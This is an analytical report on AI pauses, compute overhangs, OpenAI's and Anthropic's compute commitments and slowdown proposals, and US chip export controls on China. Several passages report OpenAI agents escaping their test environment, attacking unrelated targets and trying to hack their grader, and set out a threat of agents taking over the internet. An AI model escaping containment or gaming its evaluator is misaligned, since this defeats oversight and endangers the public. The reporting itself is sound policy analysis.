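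He was writing about when to build AGI, but his reasoning also applies to a pause. If a rule stopped developers from training models more capable than their latest ones, factories would keep making chips and new data centres would keep opening. Developers would use the additional hardware to serve customers and run permitted experiments. When the rule ended, they could move much of it to training. The first new model would then be much larger than the last one, and nobody would have had the chance to study models of intermediate size. A dangerous ability that would otherwise have appeared first in a weak form might appear at nearly full strength.

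In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists overhangs among the possible downsides of restraint. He worries that the built-up progress could harm a society that has not adapted to it. He still favours building the ability to slow AI development, because safety research needs time.

The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts and how much hardware arrives during it. If a developer always gives its largest run the same share of its compute for the same number of days, then

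**jump in training compute = gᶠᵀ**

where *g* is the normal yearly growth factor, *T* is the length of the pause in years, and *f* is the fraction of normal growth that continues, measured on a logarithmic scale. With *f* = ½, compute grows in a year by the factor it would normally reach in six months. For a developer whose compute normally triples each year, the results are:

| Growth during the pause | Six months | One year | Two years |
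|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| Half the normal logarithmic rate | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| None | no jump | no jump | no jump |

The training run after a one-year pause is at most three times larger than the run before it, and the developer could have reached that size by the same date without a pause. A company that trained a larger model every three months would have got there in four steps of about 1.3 times each. The pause removes the three models in between and adds a year in which more powerful models do not exist. Whether that is better overall depends on how people learn to make AI safe. They lose a lot if they learn mostly by studying each new model, but the overhang does little harm if another year of work on existing models teaches them nearly as much.

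The table also assumes developers do not change how they divide their compute. OpenAI put only about a tenth of its research compute spending into final training runs in 2024, so it could make a run several times larger without new chips. A developer could do this at any time, but would have an added reason to do so after a pause, when every competitor was restarting at once.

### Objections to the overhang argument

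One objection is that a pause would weaken the reason to buy chips. Friar describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. A ban on better models would interrupt that cycle. OpenAI would be especially exposed because it depends on outside money, which investors might not supply if they expected slower growth. The middle row of the table would then be more realistic than the top one.

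However, suppliers would still deliver under contracts signed before a pause. Because chips take months to make and data centres take years to build, much of the hardware due to arrive in a one-year pause would result from decisions made before it began. OpenAI has some room to adjust. Friar wrote in January that it commits capital in stages as demand appears, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects advance. In Ohio, OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available. But other companies may still build where OpenAI pulls out. After OpenAI rejected the Abilene expansion, Microsoft partnered with the builder on an adjacent 900-megawatt site. To reach the bottom row of the table, a government would have to stop deliveries to the whole industry.

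This reply gets weaker as a pause gets longer. Over three or four years, much more of the new hardware would depend on orders that companies had not yet placed, and on lenders who could still withdraw. The Ohio and Georgia projects both run to 2032, and OpenAI announced them before either had all its financing settled.

Demand for existing models gives companies a reason to keep buying chips during a pause, since about half of OpenAI's compute already goes to inference, but it also makes some of those chips harder to move to training afterwards. A developer that was using all its new data centres to serve paying customers would have to turn some of them away to use all the added hardware for one training run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the summer of 2026 that the company had to make "hard decisions" about which models to train because compute was short.

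On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By these figures, total use fell by only about 2%, and OpenAI could later move the GPUs back. One week is weak evidence about purchases over a year, but it supports the claim that when a developer restricts one use of its computing power, that power goes to other uses.

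Governments could also limit the jump by lifting restrictions in stages. Suppose developers' compute triples during a one-year pause and keeps tripling each year afterward. A regulator could then let the largest permitted run grow ninefold a year, or about 1.7 times every three months. After one year the limit would catch up with the available compute, and developers would have trained several intermediate models. If the limit only tripled each year, it would never catch up. This approach would be difficult to enforce because the regulator would need to check the size of training runs for a year after the pause, while companies with unused training capacity pressed for faster increases.

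Training methods could also improve during a pause. If they kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates, and hardware also tripled during a one-year pause, the next training run would be equivalent to using nine times as much computing power as before with the old methods. But many methods need testing at large scale, which a pause might forbid. If research stalled completely, the increase would be threefold, and if hardware purchases stopped too, there would be no increase. A rule that covers only final training runs would allow most experiments to continue, so the ninefold increase would remain possible.

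There is little historical evidence that technologies leap ahead after a halt. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for such cases in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and found no clear examples. AI could be an exception, since developers can use additional hardware to train a larger model within months.

### Altman's chip-factory plans

In February 2024, a year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's capacity to make chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) that this contradicted the case for building AGI early. If an early start is safer because fewer chips exist, making far more of them would remove part of the advantage.

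Altman wrote on X that month that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than people were planning to build, and called this crucial to economic competitiveness. In a podcast interview in March, he distanced himself from the $7 trillion figure. He did not address the overhang in either the post or the interview.

A defender of the plan could reply that an overhang consists of compute that developers have but cannot use for training. If developers use every new chip as it arrives, additional factories speed up progress without creating a sudden jump. That is a fair answer as long as training never stops, but by Altman's own reasoning, faster production makes any later pause riskier. If compute grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, a one-year pause could end with a fivefold jump. Faster production also weakens his original case, which relied on slow improvement after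 AGI arrives. The same criticism applies to Stargate, which is adding hardware through contracts with existing suppliers.

### OpenAI's position on slowing down in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly discussing a slowdown. In June, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". In July, after its agents broke out of their test environment, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 26 August, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI (2026).

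OpenAI kept adding compute during this period. It announced the Ohio lease nine days before that update and gave "frontier training" as one reason. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, so the lease did not shorten the hold, but it shows that OpenAI expected to train larger models later and wanted the hardware ready.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), turned this into a policy position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and it wanted mandatory national regulation and international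 standards for when development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that safety should take priority if developers could not meet certain safety standards without slowing down.

This commitment to restraint is conditional and leaves OpenAI free to keep expanding. Lehane proposed no limit on compute, no date for a slowdown and no measure of how much slowing would be enough. The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's safety framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

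The US government was less willing to consider a halt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Carlsmith disputes the assumption that each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. With these odds, the country should race if it expects its rival to race, but it may do better to hold back if it can verify that its rival is holding back too.

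## Anthropic: nearly a trillion dollars of compute contracts and a call to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. About six weeks later, the company published the prospectus for its initial public offering. An amendment in November put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had to describe its contract terms to investors, so it is the better case for judging whether a company with such large compute obligations can afford to slow down.

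### What Anthropic has signed

The contracts became public on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which left the total blank. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an amendment a week later put the total at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. A further amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

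Anthropic's firmest obligations are minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that if Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The Microsoft minimum has risen from $44.9 billion in the amendment of 2 November to $47.2 billion, according to Souissi (2026) in *L'IPO d'Anthropic, argent et pouvoir*. The table compares these contracts with the rental from SpaceX.

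| Provider | Amount | Period | Ways to end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
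| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side may give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The three cloud minimums add up to $278.5 billion, about 31% of the total.

Leases make up another large part. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners obtain the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips inside. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could keep scarce compute for their own models. It secures space in data centres early but puts off its commitments to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". If its growth slowed, it could order fewer chips, though it might still owe money for the space.

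SpaceX's contracts are the easiest of Anthropic's large compute contracts to leave. Later deals raised the rent from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, and 90 days of rent at the full rate comes to about $9.3 billion. Anthropic also disclosed that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and that this costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It did not name the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX rental first once cheaper capacity arrived.

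A further share of the total may never fall due. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion could be terminated or depended on conditions its partners had yet to meet, such as raising money, finding facilities or getting permits. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda cannot secure the lease on a facility. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due in the first year. The SpaceX rental would cost more than that in two months, so most of that rental cannot be in this group. According to Souissi, the group had fallen to $186.2 billion of the $900.9 billion by the third amendment, on 17 November, which leaves about $715 billion outside it.

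### Why press totals differ

Published totals for these contracts vary widely. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus (republished by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). On the day the public version appeared, Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported up to $750 billion. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the sum at roughly $800 billion.

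The October prospectus had no overall figure, so each writer added up a different set of contracts. Forlini took $417 billion of signed deals and added $125 billion to $150 billion for more capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. That addition matches Anthropic's estimate for extra Google chips, which have no fixed price and are not in Anthropic's own table of obligations. Kahn added the chip leases to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. The press range of about $540 billion to $900 billion is therefore a poor measure of how fast Anthropic was buying. The final increase, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, reflects the later amendment.

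Anthropic's own figure is the best one to use, provided it keeps the company's description of it as purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute and infrastructure. It is not a forecast of spending, which could be lower if partners fail to deliver or Anthropic uses its rights to cancel. Spending could also be higher, because Souissi counts another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected purchases without fixed amounts, including the extra Google chips. The figure also doesn't measure computing power, since the same money will probably buy much faster chips in 2035 than in 2027.

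### The September essay: why slow down now?

Amodei (2026) has changed his mind about slowing AI. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have made good use of the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

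Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He also thought that current models had become very useful to study, and that an extra year or two for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger.

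This account of 2023 is open to doubt. The Future of Life Institute's letter proposed using the pause to agree on safety protocols and arrange outside audits, which did not require models capable of deception. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. His argument could also justify postponing a slowdown every year, because next year's models will probably be more informative than today's. It supports slowing down now only when combined with his other claim, that models are nearly dangerous enough to make further delay too risky.

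The essay proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support.
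- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators access, without waiting for competitors. Amodei called this access the key to checking any commitment to slow down. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The essay's three steps would restrict how fast developers use compute to make models more capable, but not how many chips they may buy. Anthropic's purchases therefore do not directly contradict the essay, but they might make it harder for the company to do what the essay asks.

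### The November essay: a law, a delay and a waiting period

On 30 November, ten days after the share offering closed, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

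*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail of Amodei's proposal. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. To pace the frontier, he prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, whereas the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, prefers to cap the compute used for AI research.

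The speed limit would require a developer to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. The rule does not require Anthropic to turn off any chips. It can keep using older models for that research and use the new model for safety work.

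Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei added that the company would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

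He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But when the AI Futures Project modelled the delay, its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Both assessments could be right, because a competitor could gain six weeks in the market while Anthropic's experiments continued and the delayed run started with better methods. Final training runs can be a small part of a developer's research compute, as they were in OpenAI's 2024 spending.

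The waiting period has a larger effect in the same model. If a developer waited 14 days after every new frontier model, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians, and they are very uncertain. They assume the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, and Lifland calls these assumptions generous.

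### What a slowdown would do to revenue

Anthropic's contracts arguably make slowing down harder because the company owes large sums years in advance, while many of its customers can cut back or leave at short notice. Businesses that pay according to use supplied about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. In a passage Kahn quotes, the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

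Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, a pace of about $68 billion a year. That is close to the $70.7 billion due in the first year of its payment schedule. Another $380.9 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by more than 70% from its third-quarter pace to match those payments, and that would leave nothing for salaries or other costs. Some of the payments are conditional, so the company may need less growth than this, but if its revenue stayed flat it would eventually run short of money.

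Anthropic could afford to slow down for a few months, but probably not to go several years without growth. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share, and the banks used their full option to buy more (Anthropic, 2026). By Souissi's figures, the offering and a private sale of shares brought in about $117 billion after fees. Together, the existing funds and the new money would cover the first year's obligations about three and a half times.

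In December 2025, Amodei told a New York Times conference that Anthropic chooses its capacity around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If that were still true, its contracts would leave room for much slower growth than it expects. But he said this before Anthropic signed its large Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026. The prospectus also included a warning that revenue growth would probably decline.

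Slowing down training would not necessarily reduce revenue, because the same chips can serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so most of its computing costs went to work that a slowdown could reduce. In the third quarter, it was also renting expensive compute at short notice because demand exceeded its long-term supply. If it moved chips from training to serving customers, Anthropic could drop some of those rentals and save money, at least for a few months.

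How long that works depends on competitors. Customers who pay by use can switch when another company releases a better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. Revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, but a longer period of weaker models might stop the growth, especially as Anthropic would have to keep paying the cloud companies while its customers left.

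An industry-wide slowdown would remove much of this pressure. If no rival could release a much better model, customers would have less reason to leave, and Anthropic could earn more from the models it already had. Its payments would still rise on the same schedule, so it would need to find new uses or buyers for those models. A long halt would be difficult whether Anthropic stopped alone or with everyone else, but its contracts give it more reason to avoid slowing down alone than to oppose a rule that applied to everyone.

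### What six weeks cost

A simple calculation seems to show that even six weeks are extremely expensive. If the $70.7 billion were spread evenly over the year, about $8 billion would fall due in an average six weeks:

**$70.7 billion × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ $8.2 billion**

The training delay costs Anthropic the revenue it loses because its next model arrives later, minus whatever it earns or saves by using the reserved chips for other work in the meantime. The contract payments are not part of this cost, because Anthropic owes them whether it starts pretraining in November or January.

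Nobody outside the company can calculate that amount, but Anthropic's recent growth allows a rough estimate. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If it would otherwise have kept rising by that much each quarter, and the delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, quarterly revenue would be about $2.5 billion lower than without the delay (5.4 × 6 ÷ 13) until Anthropic caught up. This estimate is probably too high, since existing models also attract new customers, though it could be too low if a rival used the six weeks to win large accounts permanently.

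Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This suggests that shareholders did not see a six-week delay as a serious threat to the company's ability to pay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

### Who could make Anthropic speed up?

Shareholders would find it difficult to overrule a decision to slow down. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board.

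Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. In 2026, Google invested $20 billion in Anthropic shares, Nvidia $10 billion, Amazon $5 billion and AMD $2.5 billion. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they cannot block a slowdown by voting against it. They have more influence through financing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A slowdown that reduced revenue could therefore also reduce the funding available to Anthropic during the slowdown.

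Broadcom's financing has the opposite effect in the short run. The chip company has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, as payment for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. That would help Anthropic through a period of weak revenue. But debt that compounds at 9% doubles in about eight years, so relying on the notes would increase its need for growth later.

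Some of Anthropic's smaller partners are less financially secure. The amendment of 2 November warned that certain providers rely on outside lenders, and that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if the lenders withdrew. If Anthropic announced a long slowdown, lenders might become more cautious and some of the conditional contracts could lapse, reducing both its future compute and its future bills. Critics of the overhang argument rely on this mechanism, but at Anthropic it would affect less than a quarter of the total, and very little of what falls due in the first year.

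### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its ability to develop and run frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It also warned that it competes for this compute with some of the world's largest technology companies. Three of those companies are its main cloud suppliers, and they might learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders.

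Anthropic's October prospectus gave investors less reason to expect unilateral restraint than Amodei's essays might suggest. Mowshowitz read it as committing the company to embedded evaluators on its own, but to any further pacing only if the whole industry took part. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. If he is right, Anthropic told investors that it needed the process Amodei wanted to slow. The November measures went somewhat further than the prospectus, since Anthropic adopted the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait unilaterally, but neither measure gives up the plan to use AI in research.

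In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In the amendment of 10 November, it reported that it had reached the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The company was also unusually open about the dangers of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect misalignment. Mowshowitz still thought the filing played down both the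 danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares and to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a prospectus is imperfect evidence of what a company would do in an emergency.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

Some readers suspected that Anthropic was presenting a normal business decision as restraint. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a false claim. Anthropic's evaluators are better placed to check because they have access similar to that of staff, but they would need to see both the original training schedule and how Anthropic used the chips during the delay.

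Another possible explanation is that Anthropic called for a slowdown because it was losing ground. A general slowdown helps a developer that is falling behind, as critics said of Musk in 2023, and Anthropic had a difficult third quarter. This motive could explain why it would want a rule for the whole industry, but it does not easily explain a delay to its own next model while competitors remained free to train theirs. According to another commenter under the same post, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would set back a company trying only to catch up.

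Other critics consider the measures real but much too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver should stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow after recursive self-improvement took off, so a 14-day wait for each would total only 84 days.

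China is the main point of disagreement with the AI Futures Project. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so the United States could not slow down for several years by itself without losing its lead. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

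Amodei rejects this order of events. He considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. His plan combines talks with China and continued export controls on chips. He welcomed the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help governments respond to an accident, but it would not limit anyone's training or let either country check what the other is doing.

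Musk and OpenAI have backed slower development, but their statements include no fixed delay or waiting period. Amodei wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry. Until a law or an agreement covers all frontier companies, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait apply only to Anthropic, which can end them at any time.

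Anthropic answers the charge that acting alone achieves little with its theory of a "race to the top". It aims to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy its practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that concession as a reason to doubt the strategy, because if Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, companies that follow it will copy both its standards and its speed.

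One commenter under StanislavKrym's post defended the strategy with rough odds. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when another company does, then Anthropic makes things worse by stopping alone. The calculation leaves out any effect Anthropic has on its competitors' speed. If its models and purchases push them to hurry, the 60% would rise after Anthropic stopped, and the case for continuing would be weaker.

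Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. It would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft an average of at least roughly $34 billion a year, whether or not it used their data centres. That is about half of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, so it could pay for a while by selling its existing models. If it decided that those models were also too dangerous to sell, it would have to pay the minimums from its cash.

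## Chinese developers: obtaining chips under export controls

A common objection to pausing AI development in the United States is that Chinese companies would take the lead. How quickly they could do that depends partly on their supply of chips, which the US government has restricted since October 2022. Chinese developers have still obtained a large amount of advanced hardware, some of it legally. Outsiders can only estimate the amount.

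### What the controls cover

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the US controls on AI chips. Its rules cover foreign products that depend on American technology, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main export control starts at a TPP of 4,800.

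In early December 2026, the position was as follows:

| Chip or service | US rule | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell generation and newer | No sales to China | Chinese developers have reportedly used Blackwell chips abroad |
| Nvidia H200, one generation older | Case-by-case licences for approved buyers, with a 25% tariff | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Licence required above a size limit | Existing operators have until mid-February 2027 to obtain one |

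President Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and the US government eased its licensing policy in January 2026. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan. Each buyer was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

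The Chinese government then blocked most of the trade. It introduced its own import licences and required buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. At the roughly $30,000 that an H100 cost in 2023, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter.

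Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the United States should sell China older chips to keep it dependent on American technology. China's refusal of so many H200s weakens that argument.

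### The November rule on rented chips

Until recently the controls dealt mainly with where a chip was, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the most detailed account. Sellers now need a licence anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres networked to work as one are counted together. The rule also covers a later change of use, so an operator cannot import chips for local customers and then freely rent them to Chinese ones.

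The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000). At 40% of peak speed, these would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and take more than 50 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The limit is therefore enough for experiments and small models but not for frontier training, unless a developer can combine many sites without BIS treating them as linked.

Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would pass chips on. Operators and exporters also have to check who owns and controls their customers. Regulators enforcing a pause would need much the same records of ownership and control.

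### DeepSeek: one training run and a much larger stock

The best-known case of confusion about how many chips a company has involves the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3, the company said it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market after the first controls, which applied only to chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. The H800 computed as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so sales were legal until the United States tightened the rule in October 2023.

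Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek priced this at $2 per GPU-hour and arrived at $5.6 million, a figure that many commentators took as the cost of building the model. The figures for the run itself are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at six FLOP per parameter per token the total is

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

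To do this in 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip had to run at about a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre just below the limit could repeat the run for a Chinese customer in about four months.

But the report does not give DeepSeek's total stock of chips. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, as the report states, and also the chips that serve users. In a 2024 paper, DeepSeek researchers described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. A 2025 paper in *Nature* reported that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on 512 H800s.

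Outside estimates are much higher. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. It put about 10,000 of these as H800s and another 10,000 as H100s. Many of the rest, it believed, were H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia could then sell to China. If that is right, V3's final run used about 4% of the stock. Legal imports would hardly explain the H100s, because the controls had covered them from the start. SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that would let others check its count, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

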